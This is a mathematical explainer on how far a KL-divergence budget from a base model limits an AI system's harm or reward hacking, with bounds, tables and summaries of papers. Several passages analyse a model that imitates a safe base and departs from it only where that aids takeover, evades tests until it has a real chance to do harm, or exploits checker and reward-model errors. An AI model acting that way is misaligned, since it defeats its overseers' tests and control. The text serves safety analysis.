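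The LessWrong post *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* gives a more informal version of the hopeful view. It starts with a thought experiment about a device that brings about whatever outcome its owner asks for. The owner asks it to get their mother out of a burning building, and it does so by blowing the building up. The post argues that training methods which change action probabilities only slightly make this kind of solution less likely, unless similar strategies have already worked for the model. It adds that the model could still have some propensity for such solutions. In a reply, another user suggests that the KL term mostly acts from sentence to sentence, so it keeps the text natural but the model can still write beautiful paragraphs that conclude it should cheat.

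The KL term can strongly discourage strange text but only weakly discourage a strange plan. Gibberish requires unlikely words in every sentence, so its log ratio quickly becomes very large. A decision to cheat may require only one unlikely step, after which fluent sentences follow naturally.

### An estimate for takeover

Another LessWrong post, *To Limit Impact, Limit KL-Divergence*, applies the binary inequality to the risk of an AI takeover. It considers the blending proposal described earlier, where the weaker model is a system such as GPT-4 that has a small risk of causing a catastrophe. By the data-processing inequality, the KL limit on the blend also applies to what happens afterwards, so the post reduces the future to a yes-or-no variable, whether a takeover succeeds.

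The bound on the probability of takeover is proportional to the KL divergence allowed, but it shrinks only logarithmically as the weaker model's risk falls. The post concludes that security measures that work against a weaker model can't be guaranteed to work against a stronger one. It also notes that reward may grow more slowly than the KL limit. With normally distributed rewards, raising the limit from 1 nat to 4 doubles the largest possible gain in reward. If the weaker model has a one-in-a-million chance of takeover, the same change raises the permitted probability from 9.5% to 34%.

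One commenter objected that even if the safe model has a one-in-a-trillion chance of stabbing the commenter in the face, the KL penalty for a stabbing is only the logarithm of a trillion. That penalty, 27.6 nats, is for a certain stabbing. A 4.3% chance of one requires only a single nat, so the objection is stronger than the comment suggests.

The commenter suggested that limiting the powerful model to the safe model's most likely actions, which together make up 98% of its probability, would rule out any action with a probability of at most 1%. That works when a few ordinary actions account for nearly all the probability, but not when the safe model spreads it over thousands of actions, because a lethal action with a probability of 1% might then be the most likely one.

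### When the worst case is realistic

The harm rate reaches the maximum only if the optimizer uses its whole budget to make H more likely, which most optimizers are not designed to do. If an output's score is independent of whether it is harmful, selecting by score leaves the harm rate at p, whatever the budget. How close a real system comes to the maximum depends on how strongly its score favours harmful outputs.

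Suppose the scores of safe outputs follow a bell curve, and those of harmful outputs follow the same curve shifted upwards. The optimizer maximizes the average score within a KL budget of 1 nat. If the shift is one standard deviation, the harm rate rises from one in a million to about 4 in a million. With a shift of three it reaches 70 in a million, and with a shift of five about 0.1%. The harm rate gets near the maximum the budget allows only when the shift is around ten standard deviations, where it is 4.4%. For smaller shifts, nearly all of the divergence comes from choosing better-scoring safe outputs.

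The hack rate can also come close to the worst case when nobody designed the reward to favour hacks (wrong solutions that pass an automated checker), if honest solutions are much rarer than hacks. Suppose the checker passes or fails each solution, and the base model produces a hack once in a million attempts and an honest solution 10% of the time. A budget of 1 nat can raise the pass rate from 10% to 68.9%. Since all passing solutions get the same score, hacks also become 6.9 times as likely, or 6.9 in a million. Now suppose the task is so hard that honest solutions occur only once in ten million attempts, while hacks are as common as before. The same budget can raise the pass rate to 9.6%, and ten out of eleven passing solutions are hacks, so the hack rate is 8.7%.

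Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that proxies normally favour catastrophe when agents are very capable. They study agents that choose a policy by scoring its outcomes with an imperfect reward function. Under their conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe, but optimizing almost any fixed reward function of this kind leads to catastrophe if the agent is capable enough. One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software. Random actions would do little damage, because even getting a code change accepted takes considerable skill. In the terms used here, p is tiny and the highest-scoring outcomes lie in H.

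The agent in Marklund and colleagues' theorem maximizes the proxy without any KL limit, so the theorem doesn't show how much an agent with a budget of 1 nat would favour dangerous outcomes over ordinary improvements. They also prove that constraining the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes. Whether a KL budget could act as that constraint depends on how the proxy scores everything the agent could do before it reaches the dangerous outcomes.

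When a model's safety is unknown, we should plan for the worst case. In the blending proposal, the powerful model determines where the divergence occurs. If it is trying to take over, it can imitate the weaker model almost everywhere and depart from it only at the few points where that helps. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) adjusts language models to produce chosen events more often, including events as rare as one in a billion, so deliberately selecting for a rare event is also technically feasible.

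Ordinary testing would expose some of these systems. If a system did harm on 9.5% of its outputs whatever the circumstances, a test of 50 outputs would reveal it more than 99% of the time. Testing offers much less protection against a model that behaves well until it has a real opportunity to do harm, or against a harm that is irreversible the first time it happens.

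## How does a budget bound expected harm when harms differ in size?

The bounds so far count every harmful output the same. When harms differ in size, a KL budget limits expected harm only if very large harms are rare enough under the base. If their probability falls at least exponentially with size, the limit is finite and often modest. If it falls more slowly, as it does for many financial losses, no budget above zero limits expected harm.

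### From a budget to a bound on averages

Let h(y) again be the damage that output y does, and write E_P and E_Q for averages over the outputs of P and Q. The basic tool is an inequality that Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan published in the 1970s. For any function f of the output,

E_Q[f] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln E_P[exp(f)].

To prove it, multiply each P(y) by exp(f(y)), then divide by Z = E_P[exp(f)] so that the probabilities add up to 1. The result is an exponential tilt of P, which we can call T. Since T(y)/P(y) = exp(f(y))/Z, the log ratio of any output splits into

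ln( Q(y)/P(y) ) = ln( Q(y)/T(y) ) + f(y) − ln Z.

Averaging over Q's outputs gives

KL(Q‖P) = KL(Q‖T) + E_Q[f] − ln Z.

KL(Q‖T) is never negative, so dropping it and rearranging proves the inequality. The two sides are equal only when Q is T itself.

To apply this to harm, set f = λh for some positive number λ, and divide by λ. Every Q within the budget then satisfies

E_Q[h] ≤ ( k + ln E_P[exp(λh)] ) / λ.

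Each positive λ gives a valid bound, so we can choose the λ that gives the smallest one. The term k/λ is large if λ is too small, and the exponential average gives too much weight to extreme harms if λ is too large.

In the earlier three-output system, with harm scores of 0, 1 and 100, expected harm rose from 1.29 to 7.58 at a divergence of 0.296 nats. For a budget of that size, the bound on expected harm is 31.6 with λ = 0.01 and 57 with λ = 0.1. The bound is tightest at λ = 0.0292, where it is 15.9.

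Some distribution within the budget actually reaches 15.9. It is the tilt that multiplies each P(y) by exp(λh(y)), and at the best λ its divergence from P is exactly k. In the example it produces plain answers 59.1% of the time, flattering ones 25.2% and dangerous instructions 15.7%. So the worst case is the base tilted toward harm. (KL-regularized training tilts the base toward reward in the same way, so it produces this worst case only if reward rises in proportion to harm.)

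*Measuring Distribution Model Risk* (Breuer and Csiszár, 2013) solves the same problem for investment losses and also covers budgets too large for a tilt. With such a budget, Q can put all its probability on the largest possible harm, which requires at least 4.6 nats in the example.

### Bounded harm

Suppose that no output can do more than B units of harm, and that all we know about the base is its expected harm, μ. For each output, flip a coin that lands heads with probability h(y)/B. Heads then comes up with probability μ/B under P and E_Q[h]/B under Q. The data-processing inequality covers random processing like this, so

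kl( E_Q[h]/B ‖ μ/B ) ≤ k.

The Donsker–Varadhan inequality leads to the same bound. The curve exp(λh) lies below the line joining its values at h = 0 and h = B. For a given μ, the average of exp(λh) is therefore largest when every output does either no harm or the maximum harm B. Optimizing λ for that case gives the binary KL divergence.

The first section described two systems, one that does one unit of damage every time and one that does a million units one time in a million. With a budget of 1 nat, the second system's expected harm can rise from 1 unit to about 95,000. The first system's can't rise at all, because every output the base can produce does exactly one unit of damage. A bound that uses only μ and B has to allow for the second system, so knowing more about how harm varies under the base can make the bound much tighter.

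### Harm with thin tails

Some harms have no natural maximum, but their extreme values are very rare. We call harm sub-Gaussian under P, with parameter σ, if

ln E_P[exp(λ(h − μ))] ≤ λ²σ²/2 for every λ.

A normal distribution with standard deviation σ meets this condition with equality. Substituting it into the bound gives

E_Q[h] ≤ μ + k/λ + λσ²/2.

The last two terms have the smallest sum when they are equal, which happens at λ = √(2k)/σ. The result is

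E_Q[h] ≤ μ + σ√(2k).

The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) derives the same optimum in terms of a multiplier σ/√(2k), which is the reciprocal of this λ. The previous section used the same bound for normally distributed rewards.

The parameter σ can be much larger than the standard deviation, and using the standard deviation in its place produces false guarantees. A yes-or-no harm with a probability of one in a million has a standard deviation of 0.001. With σ = 0.001, the formula would cap the harm rate at 0.14% for a budget of 1 nat, but the true maximum is 9.5%. The smallest σ that satisfies the condition for this harm is about 0.19, which gives a bound of 27%. If we know only that harm lies between 0 and 1, we have to use σ = 1/2, and the formula becomes Pinsker's inequality.

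Sub-gamma harm has somewhat heavier tails. It satisfies a weaker condition with two parameters, v and c:

ln E_P[exp(λ(h − μ))] ≤ λ²v / (2(1 − cλ)) for λ between 0 and 1/c.

To optimize the bound, substitute u = λ/(1 − cλ), which makes 1/λ equal to 1/u + c. The bound becomes μ + ck + k/u + uv/2, and the best u is √(2k/v). This gives

E_Q[h] ≤ μ + √(2vk) + ck.

The extra term, ck, hardly matters for small budgets but dominates for large ones. The table compares two harms, each with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 under the base. One is normal, so it is negative for some outputs, meaning they do good. The other is exponential, which is sub-gamma with v = c = 1.

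| Budget (nats) | Normal harm, exact maximum | Exponential harm, exact maximum | Exponential harm, sub-gamma bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.45 | 1.52 | 1.55 |
| 1 | 2.41 | 3.15 | 3.41 |
| 10 | 5.47 | 13.6 | 15.5 |

At 0.1 nats the two maxima are close together, so the average and standard deviation of the harm are nearly enough to estimate either one. At 10 nats the maximum for the exponential harm is more than twice the maximum for the normal one. A developer who relies on a large budget therefore has to know how common extreme harms are under the base, and tests are least likely to produce those harms.

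### Entropic value-at-risk

In finance, the largest expected loss over all distributions within a fixed KL divergence of P is the entropic value-at-risk. Ahmadi-Javid (2012), in *Entropic Value-at-Risk*, proposed it as a measure of risk whose definition is closely related to KL divergence. It depends on a probability α, and *Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026) gives its two equivalent forms. The first is the smallest value, over positive λ, of

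( ln E_P[exp(λh)] + ln(1/α) ) / λ.

The entropic value-at-risk at confidence level 1 − α is the largest expected loss under any Q with KL(Q‖P) ≤ ln(1/α). It equals the Donsker–Varadhan bound with a budget of k = ln(1/α), so a budget of 3 nats corresponds to an α of about 5%, and a budget of 1 nat to about 37%.

Suppose Q produces only the worst 5% of the base's outputs, in their usual proportions. Each of those outputs becomes 20 times as likely, so the divergence is ln 20, or about 3 nats. Under a budget of k nats, every output of a system could therefore come from the worst fraction e^(−k) of the base's outputs. At 10 nats, that fraction is about one in 22,000.

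The average of the worst α of outcomes is a standard risk measure, the conditional value-at-risk, and tilting can do even more harm than that. Ahmadi-Javid and Fallah-Tafti (2017), in *Portfolio Optimization with Entropic Value-at-Risk*, give formulas for normal losses. At an α of 5%, the loss that the base exceeds 5% of the time is 1.64 standard deviations above the mean. The average of the worst 5% is 2.06 above it, and the entropic value-at-risk is 2.45 above it. They note that the entropic measure is also the tightest limit on the other two that the Chernoff inequality can give. (That inequality bounds the probability of a large loss using the average of its exponential.)

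Calculating the worst case exactly takes some work for most distributions. *Properties of the entropic risk measure EVaR in relation to selected distributions* calculates it for losses with exponential, gamma, Poisson and several other distributions, using the Lambert function.

Financial analysts usually apply these tools to uncertainty about the true distribution. For Breuer and Csiszár, P is a best guess at how markets behave, and Q is the unknown truth. The mathematics is the same, but the interpretation matters when P gives some states zero probability. *Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* points out that entropic value-at-risk ignores losses in those states. Such losses can't occur under any Q within the budget if P is the real base distribution, but if P is only an estimate of it, they may be the losses that the developer failed to anticipate.

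### The same limit applies to rewards

The same proof works if we replace the harm h with a reward r, and the inequality then limits how much an optimizer can gain. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) uses it to explain why, in earlier experiments, a language model's reward rose roughly with the square root of its KL divergence from the base. If the reward is sub-Gaussian under the base, no training algorithm that stays within the budget k can raise the expected reward by more than σ√(2k).

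Mroueh also proves that, under mild conditions, drawing n outputs and keeping the one with the highest reward gives a divergence of at most ln n − (n − 1)/n. For fifty outputs that is 2.93 nats, so the average reward can rise by at most 2.42σ. If rewards are normally distributed, the gain is about 2.25σ, which is more than 90% of the largest gain possible with the same divergence.

The limit applies to the reward the optimizer uses, which may differ from what people want. Mroueh shows that the gain in true reward falls short of the gain in the proxy when the proxy increasingly overestimates quality as the system moves away from its base. He also suggests raising the limit by choosing a base model whose rewards have heavier tails, such as sub-gamma ones. That would help only if the unusually high scores reflected unusually good outputs. If they came from scoring errors, the higher limit would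 give the optimizer more room to exploit those errors.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) uses the worst case to guard against such errors. The method takes several reward models that may disagree about an output and assumes an adversary who shifts weight toward the lowest scores, with a penalty of β per nat. This gives a cautious reward of −β · ln E[exp(−r/β)], where the average is over the reward models. Suppose eight models give an output a score of 1 and two give it −1. The ordinary average is 0.6, but the cautious reward is 0.18 when β is 1 and −0.84 when β is 0.1. An output that only some of the models score highly therefore becomes a less attractive target. The paper warns that its estimate becomes unstable when the scores are heavy-tailed, and suggests a quantile-based method for that case.

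### When no budget limits the average

For a heavy-tailed harm, E_P[exp(λh)] is infinite for every positive λ, so the Donsker–Varadhan bound is infinite too. No other inequality can give a finite bound under the same KL budget, because the worst-case expected harm within that budget is infinite.

Suppose that the base does more than t units of harm with probability t⁻² for every t above 1, so its expected harm is 2. The bounds on single events still hold. Harm above one million has a base probability of one in a trillion, so a budget of 1 nat keeps its probability to at most 4.3%. But expected harm also depends on the size of the harm. For any level t, the coin-flip construction from the previous section gives a Q that exceeds t with probability at least k/ln(1/p), which here is k/(2 ln t). Its expected harm is therefore at least t · k/(2 ln t). With a budget of 1 nat, this lower bound is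 about 36,000 when t is one million and 24 million when t is one billion, and it grows without limit as t increases.

Tiny budgets also fail to keep expected harm low. Suppose Q gives harms above one million units a probability of 10⁻⁵, compared with 10⁻¹² under the base, and keeps the base's relative probabilities above and below that threshold. Q's KL divergence from the base is then only about 0.00015 nats. Harms above one million average two million, so they add 20 units to the expected harm, which rises from 2 to about 22. If Q instead gives harms above one billion a probability of 10⁻⁶, the divergence is only about 0.00003 nats, and expected harm rises to about 2,000.

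Kwa and colleagues prove this for every heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean. However large a target M and however small a budget ε we choose, some distribution has a mean above M and a KL divergence from the base of less than ε. (Breuer and Csiszár had proved an equivalent result for investment losses in 2013.) The proof generalizes the example:

1. Choose a level t, and raise the probability of exceeding it to c/t, where c is any constant. Keep the proportions on each side of t the same.
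2. The harms above t are all larger than t, so for large t expected harm rises by about c or more.
3. The divergence is at most about (c/t) · ln( 1/P(h > t) ).
4. Because the tail is heavy, P(h > t) is eventually larger than exp(−at) for any positive a, however small. The logarithm is then less than at, so the divergence is less than ca.
5. Since a can be as small as we like, the divergence goes to zero as t grows, while the rise in expected harm stays at c or more.

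Real systems have a finite number of possible outputs, so their harm has a maximum and is never heavy-tailed in the strict sense. Kwa and colleagues treat a distribution as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well. A maximum makes the bound on expected harm finite, but the bound can still be far too large to be useful. If expected harm is 2 under the base and the maximum is ten billion, the bound for bounded harm allows expected harm of up to about 540 million with a budget of 1 nat.

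### Catastrophic Goodhart

Kwa and colleagues, who were studying errors in rewards, write the proxy reward as V + X, where V is an output's true value and X is the error in its score. Suppose X is heavy-tailed and V is not. A system can then get an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence by producing rare outputs with enormous errors. The average of V can improve only slightly within such a small KL budget, because V has thin tails. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

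The theorem implies only that the system is no better than its base. Catastrophe follows if the outputs with enormous errors also do enormous harm. In that case, V also has a heavy tail on the harmful side, which the KL budget doesn't control either.

Such a system would also be hard to catch by sampling its outputs. In the example above, a test of 10,000 outputs would miss the extreme harms about 90% of the time. Training might reveal them more easily. An optimizer that learns by trial and error normally has to encounter an extreme reward before it can reinforce the behaviour that earned it, and a score a million times higher than usual is easy to notice. A system that could work out which behaviour earns extreme rewards without trying it would avoid that check.

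Thin tails help but aren't sufficient. Kwa and colleagues show that if the error X and the true value V are independent and both have thin tails, weakening the KL penalty can raise true value without limit. But they doubt that the errors in real reward models are independent of quality. They also describe a case where the errors are zero on average but larger for middling outputs than for excellent ones. Selecting for very high scores then mostly finds middling outputs whose errors happened to raise their scores.

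Developers can always give the proxy thin tails by clipping it to a fixed range. But clipping limits only the proxy's values, and it can make the proxy less accurate. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose profits are heavy-tailed. If its reward is clipped, a large loss and a ruinous one can get the same reward, so the agent has no incentive to avoid the ruinous loss more than the large one.

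### Tests of reward models in 2024

Kwa and colleagues tested whether reward models' scores have heavy tails in practice, using two open models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens. With Starling they also scored 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model, which is closer to how developers use a reward model. Starling's scores on the Llama text looked approximately normal, as did the smaller model's scores on random tokens. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

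Random samples rarely include extreme values, so Kwa and colleagues also ran a search for token sequences with unusually high rewards. The best sequence scored 2.24, against an average of −0.33 for the Llama model's own text, but its log probability under that model was −1,339.7. A system that produced it 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like the Llama model would have a divergence of

0.01 × ( ln 0.01 + 1,339.7 ) ≈ 13.35 nats,

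and its average reward would rise by only 0.026. Simply selecting the highest-scoring ordinary outputs would gain far more for the same divergence.

These results suggest that catastrophic Goodhart was not a practical problem for those reward models. They don't rule it out even for those models, because the search covered a tiny part of a space of more than 10^2000 sequences. Both models are also small by current standards, and Kwa and colleagues expected that rewards based on real-world outcomes might have much heavier tails.

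### Replacing KL with Rényi divergence

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose a different kind of budget. The Rényi divergence of order α, for α above 1, is

D_α(Q‖P) = ln( E_Q[ (Q/P)^(α−1) ] ) / (α − 1).

The Rényi divergence of order α approaches KL divergence as α falls to 1, and the logarithm of the largest density ratio as α grows. (This α is unrelated to the one in entropic value-at-risk.) Higher orders put more weight on outputs with large density ratios, so rare but extreme changes increase the divergence much more. Raising the probability of harms above one million from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁵ gives a KL divergence of 0.00015 nats, but a Rényi divergence of 4.6 nats at order 2 and 10.4 nats at order 3.

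The guarantee of Zhang and colleagues applies to sub-Weibull scores, which satisfy

P( |h| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 · exp( −(t/K)^θ )

for some scale K. A θ of 2 gives sub-Gaussian tails, a θ of 1 gives exponential ones, and anything below 1 is heavy-tailed. They prove that

E_Q[h] − E_P[h] ≤ C · ( 2^(1/θ) · ( D_α(Q‖P) + c )^(1/θ) + 2 ),

where C measures how widely the scores spread under the base, and c depends only on α and θ. The right-hand side is finite for every finite Rényi budget, so the average can't grow without limit as it can under a KL budget.

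The constants are too large for the theorem to certify that expected harm is low. With α = 2 and θ = 1/2, the theorem's conditions make c at least 9.1. The bound then allows a rise of 412C for a budget of 1 nat, and 335C even for a budget of zero, which means Q and P are identical. Zhang and colleagues list as an open question whether the constants are sharp.

The theorem also excludes power laws such as t⁻², whose tails are heavier than those of any sub-Weibull distribution. Hölder's inequality, which Zhang and colleagues use elsewhere in the paper, covers power laws if the order is high enough. The average of h^(α/(α−1)) must be finite under the base, so a tail of t⁻² requires an order above 2. At order 3, a budget of 1 nat limits expected harm in the example to about 4.9, compared with 2 under the base, while a KL budget of the same size sets no limit.

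The best-of-n rule can select an output only if it is among the n draws, so it makes no output more than n times as likely. Expected harm can therefore rise at most n-fold, however heavy its tail. Zhang and colleagues show that for sub-Weibull rewards, the average reward grows more slowly than this, in line with (ln n)^(1/θ).

They also compared the KL and Rényi penalties in training. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model against a 0.5-billion-parameter proxy reward model for up to 1,500 steps, then used a stronger reward model to score the results on 128 held-out prompts. The proxy's scores did not have heavy tails, so they created some by raising the absolute value of each score to the power of 6, 8 or 10 and keeping its sign. This preserves the ranking of outputs but makes extreme scores far more influential. With the KL penalty, the proxy reward generally kept rising as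 the model moved away from its base model, while the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, the stronger model's score typically rose and levelled off.

In a second experiment, the large rewards came from flaws in a reward model. Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 5,000 prompts to attack an 8-billion-parameter reward model, using a method that finds token sequences, often meaningless, with abnormally high scores. Under the KL penalty, the scores developed a heavier upper tail than under Rényi penalties of order 2 or 4, and a separate reward model's scores for the same outputs rose and then fell. Under the Rényi penalties, both scores tended to rise together and level off. Optimizing against a reward model can therefore produce extreme scores that were absent from the 2024 random samples.

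The experiments support the theory's prediction, but they don't isolate the effect of the divergence type. Zhang and colleagues used the same coefficient, β = 1, for every penalty. Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than KL divergence, so the same coefficient restrains the model more strongly at higher orders. A KL penalty with a larger coefficient might also have stopped training before the collapse. In a further test, they added heavy-tailed noise to the rewards and found no collapse at orders from 2 to 10, but they didn't include a KL run for comparison. In each case, they used another reward model to evaluate the results, and it may share some of the proxy's errors.

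## What does the KL-regularized optimum guarantee that an arbitrary choice within the budget does not?

The worst cases in the earlier sections come from distributions chosen to maximize harm within the budget. KL-regularized training instead has a specific optimum, the distribution that maximizes expected reward minus β times the KL divergence. This optimum makes an output more likely only if its reward is high, so it raises the harm rate only to the extent that harmful outputs receive high rewards. In the main example below, it raises a harm rate of one in a million to at most 7.4 in a million, while another distribution with the same budget of 0.5 nats reaches 5.1%. The advantage disappears if harmful outputs receive high rewards, and a trained system can lose most of it by stopping slightly short of the optimum.

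### The optimum is a tilt toward reward

The training objective gives each selected distribution Q the value

J(Q) = E_Q[r] − β · KL(Q‖P).

The proof of the Donsker–Varadhan inequality in the previous section already contains the solution. Setting f = r/β there gives the exponential tilt

T(y) = P(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z, where Z = E_P[exp(r/β)],

and the identity in that proof becomes

KL(Q‖P) = KL(Q‖T) + E_Q[r]/β − ln Z.

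Multiplying by β and substituting into the objective leaves

J(Q) = β · ln Z − β · KL(Q‖T).

The first term does not depend on Q. The second is zero when Q is T and negative for every other Q, so T is the only maximizer. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, give essentially this proof for finite output spaces, which include the outputs of any language model with a length limit. (With a heavy-tailed reward Z can be infinite, and then there is no optimum.)

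Maximizing reward under a fixed budget k also yields a tilt of the same form, as Mroueh notes, with β set so that the divergence equals k. A penalty therefore differs from a budget in that the developer fixes β rather than k, and this choice matters a great deal for rare harms.

The density ratio of T is exp(r(y)/β)/Z, which depends on the output only through its reward. Two outputs with the same reward therefore become more or less likely by the same factor, even if only one is harmful. An arbitrary Q can instead raise the probability of only the harmful outputs and leave nearly everything else as it was.

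But optimality alone guarantees nothing about harm. Any Q that gives a nonzero probability to everything the base can produce is the optimum for some reward, namely r = β · ln(Q/P). The Q in the first section's table, which made dangerous instructions seven times as likely, is the optimum for a reward that ranks dangerous instructions highest. To rule out such a Q, we need to know something about the reward, such as its range. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.5, the largest density ratio Q/P is at most e², or about 7.4, times the smallest. In that table it is 14 times the smallest, so no reward in this range could have produced that Q with this β.

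### The harm factor

Adding up T(y) over the harmful outputs gives

q = p · E_P[ exp(r/β) | H ] / E_P[ exp(r/β) ].

The fraction is the harm factor. Its numerator averages exp(r/β) over the base's harmful outputs, and its denominator averages the same quantity over all the base's outputs. For odds, the comparison is between harmful and safe outputs:

q/(1 − q) = p/(1 − p) · E_P[ exp(r/β) | H ] / E_P[ exp(r/β) | not H ].

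Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use this relation to explain why language models often become more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with a user's false belief, after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They prove that a behaviour becomes more common exactly when its average exp(r/β) is higher than the alternative's.

If reward is independent of harm under the base, the harm factor is 1 and the harm rate stays at p. Equal average rewards aren't enough, because the exponential gives extra weight to the highest rewards.

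Suppose that safe outputs all score 0.1, while 99% of harmful outputs score 0 and the other 1% score 1, so harmful outputs average only 0.01. With β = 0.5, the odds of harm fall by 13%. With β = 0.1, they rise 81-fold, because the optimum now gives far more weight to the few harmful outputs that score 1. Shapira and colleagues show that the difference in average reward determines whether the odds rise or fall when optimization is weak enough, but they warn that rare high scores can reverse the direction as optimization gets stronger. A test at a large β therefore can't establish that a smaller β is safe.

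The factor multiplies the base's existing harm rate. For systems with an imperfect safety filter, *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) distinguishes contamination, the unsafe outputs that the filter lets through, from amplification, the further increase caused by optimizing reward. Staying close to the filtered distribution limits amplification but can't remove contamination.

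### When the reward is bounded

Suppose every reward lies between 0 and R. Then exp(r/β) lies between 1 and exp(R/β), so the harm factor is at most exp(R/β), and

q ≤ p · exp(R/β).

With R = 1 and β = 0.5, the factor is at most e², so a base harm rate of one in a million becomes at most 7.4 in a million.

To compare this with a budget, we need the divergence of the tilt. Write η for 1/β, so that a larger η means harder optimization. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) proves that, as η rises, KL(T‖P) grows at a rate of η times the variance of the reward under T. A reward between 0 and R has a variance of at most R²/4. Adding up the growth from η = 0 to η = 1/β gives

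KL(T‖P) ≤ R²/(8β²).

In the example, this is 0.5 nats. An arbitrary Q within that budget can raise the harm rate to 5.1%, nearly 7,000 times the limit for the tilt.

The limit on q also falls in proportion to p, whereas the worst case under a fixed budget falls only at the logarithmic rate that Russo proved.

A high average reward under the base tightens the bound further, because an optimizer has less room to favour harmful outputs when ordinary ones already score well. By Jensen's inequality, Z is at least exp(r̄/β), where r̄ is that average, so the harm factor is at most exp((R − r̄)/β). If the average is 0.6 out of 1, harm can rise by a factor of at most 2.2.

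The same argument limits expected harm. Since no density ratio exceeds exp(R/β), the expected value of any nonnegative harm can rise by at most that factor, however heavy its tail. In the previous section's power-law example, expected harm was 2 under the base, and no KL budget could limit how far it rose. Under the tilt with R = 1 and β = 0.5, it is at most 14.8.

All of this depends on β being large enough relative to the range of rewards. For a one-in-a-million harm, the limit on q is about 2.2% at β = 0.1, and the bound is vacuous when β is below about 0.072.

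### When the reward follows a normal distribution

Many reward models have no fixed range. Suppose the rewards of safe outputs follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and harmful outputs have the same distribution shifted up by m. The average of exp(r/β) over a normal distribution with mean μ is exp(μ/β + σ²/(2β²)). The σ² term is the same for both groups and cancels in their ratio, so the tilt multiplies the odds of harm by exp(m/β).

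While harm stays rare, safe outputs account for almost all of the divergence. Tilting a normal distribution moves its mean by σ²/β and leaves its spread alone, which gives a divergence of σ²/(2β²). Setting this equal to k gives 1/β = √(2k)/σ, and the odds of harm are multiplied by about

exp( (m/σ) · √(2k) ).

An advantage of two standard deviations and a budget of 1 nat give a factor of about 17. The table shows the resulting harm rates for a base rate of one in a million.

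| Budget (nats) | Tilt, m = σ | Tilt, m = 2σ | Arbitrary Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 in a million | 7.4 in a million | 5.1% |
| 1 | 4.1 in a million | 17 in a million | 9.5% |
| 3 | 12 in a million | 134 in a million | 25.9% |
| 10 | 88 in a million | 0.7% | 76% |

The formula no longer holds for very large advantages, such as m = 10σ, because the harmful outputs then use up much of the budget.

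An advantage of two standard deviations is hard to rule out, because m is hard to measure when harm is rare. A developer who samples a million outputs from the base should expect one harmful output, and one score gives little information about an average and none about a tail. The assumption of equal spreads is just as hard to check.

### When the reward favours harm

If the reward is 1 for every harmful output and 0 for everything else, the tilted distribution gives harmful outputs the highest total probability that its KL divergence allows. Raising that probability to 9.5% with a divergence of 1 nat requires an R/β of about 11.6, which means a β of about 0.086 because R is 1.

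With β held at 0.5, the same reward would produce a harm rate of only 7.4 in a million and a divergence of 0.000008 nats. But Kwa and colleagues say that developers commonly adjust β during training to hold the divergence near a target. If the target is 1 nat, the adjustment lowers β to 0.086. The bound of exp(R/β) still holds, but the factor it allows is now about 105,000. Bounding the reward guarantees a fixed factor only if β is fixed, so a developer who targets a divergence has to check what β the adjustment has settled on.

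Dandapanthula and colleagues analyse a similar case to show how easily a test can miss it. Their base system produces one good output with probability 1 − p and a collection of bad ones with a combined probability of p. The true scores are 0 for the good output and −1 for the bad ones, but the surrogate (a cheap stand-in for the true score, such as another language model acting as a judge) gives the bad outputs a margin of γ above the good one. Bad outputs make up at least half of what the optimum produces once

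1/β ≥ ln( (1 − p)/p ) / γ.

When p is one in a million and γ = 1, this happens if β is 0.072 or less. The surrogate's mean squared error over the base's outputs is still only four in a million, so the surrogate would look like an almost perfect judge on a validation set drawn from the base.

They also computed the effect for a real model. A 27-billion-parameter model answered trivia questions after the user had voiced a wrong belief, and a judge prompted to reward agreement scored its answers. The experiment allowed only two answers per question, the correct one and the user's, so they could calculate the tilt exactly. At β = 0.25, in the notation used here, the tilt raised the error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. The model wasn't trained, so the whole increase came from the reward.

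That judge was biased on purpose, but Shapira and colleagues looked for the same problem in public reward models that nobody had built to favour agreement. For each question containing a false belief, they instructed a model to write 64 answers that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it, then compared the average scores. The endorsing answers scored higher on roughly 30–40% of the questions. To test whether this gap predicted the effect of optimization, they sampled N responses from a separate model and kept the highest-scoring one. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where endorsement had scored higher and fell on the others. The average gap is therefore a usable warning sign for common behaviours, where a developer can produce plenty of examples on both sides. A developer could in principle also instruct a model to write catastrophic outputs, but these might not resemble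 the ones the optimizer would find.

### Removing the advantage

If a developer can recognize harmful outputs, a penalty in the reward can cancel the harm factor. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that does so. In the notation used here, it is

β · ln( E_P[exp(r/β) | H] / E_P[exp(r/β) | not H] ),

subtracted from the reward of every harmful output whenever this number is positive. The harm rate then returns to p, and among all distributions with a harm rate of at most p, the result has the smallest KL divergence from the original optimum. For normal rewards with equal spread the penalty is simply m. The difficulty is the detector. Training optimizes against its mistakes as well, and harmful outputs that it misses keep their advantage.

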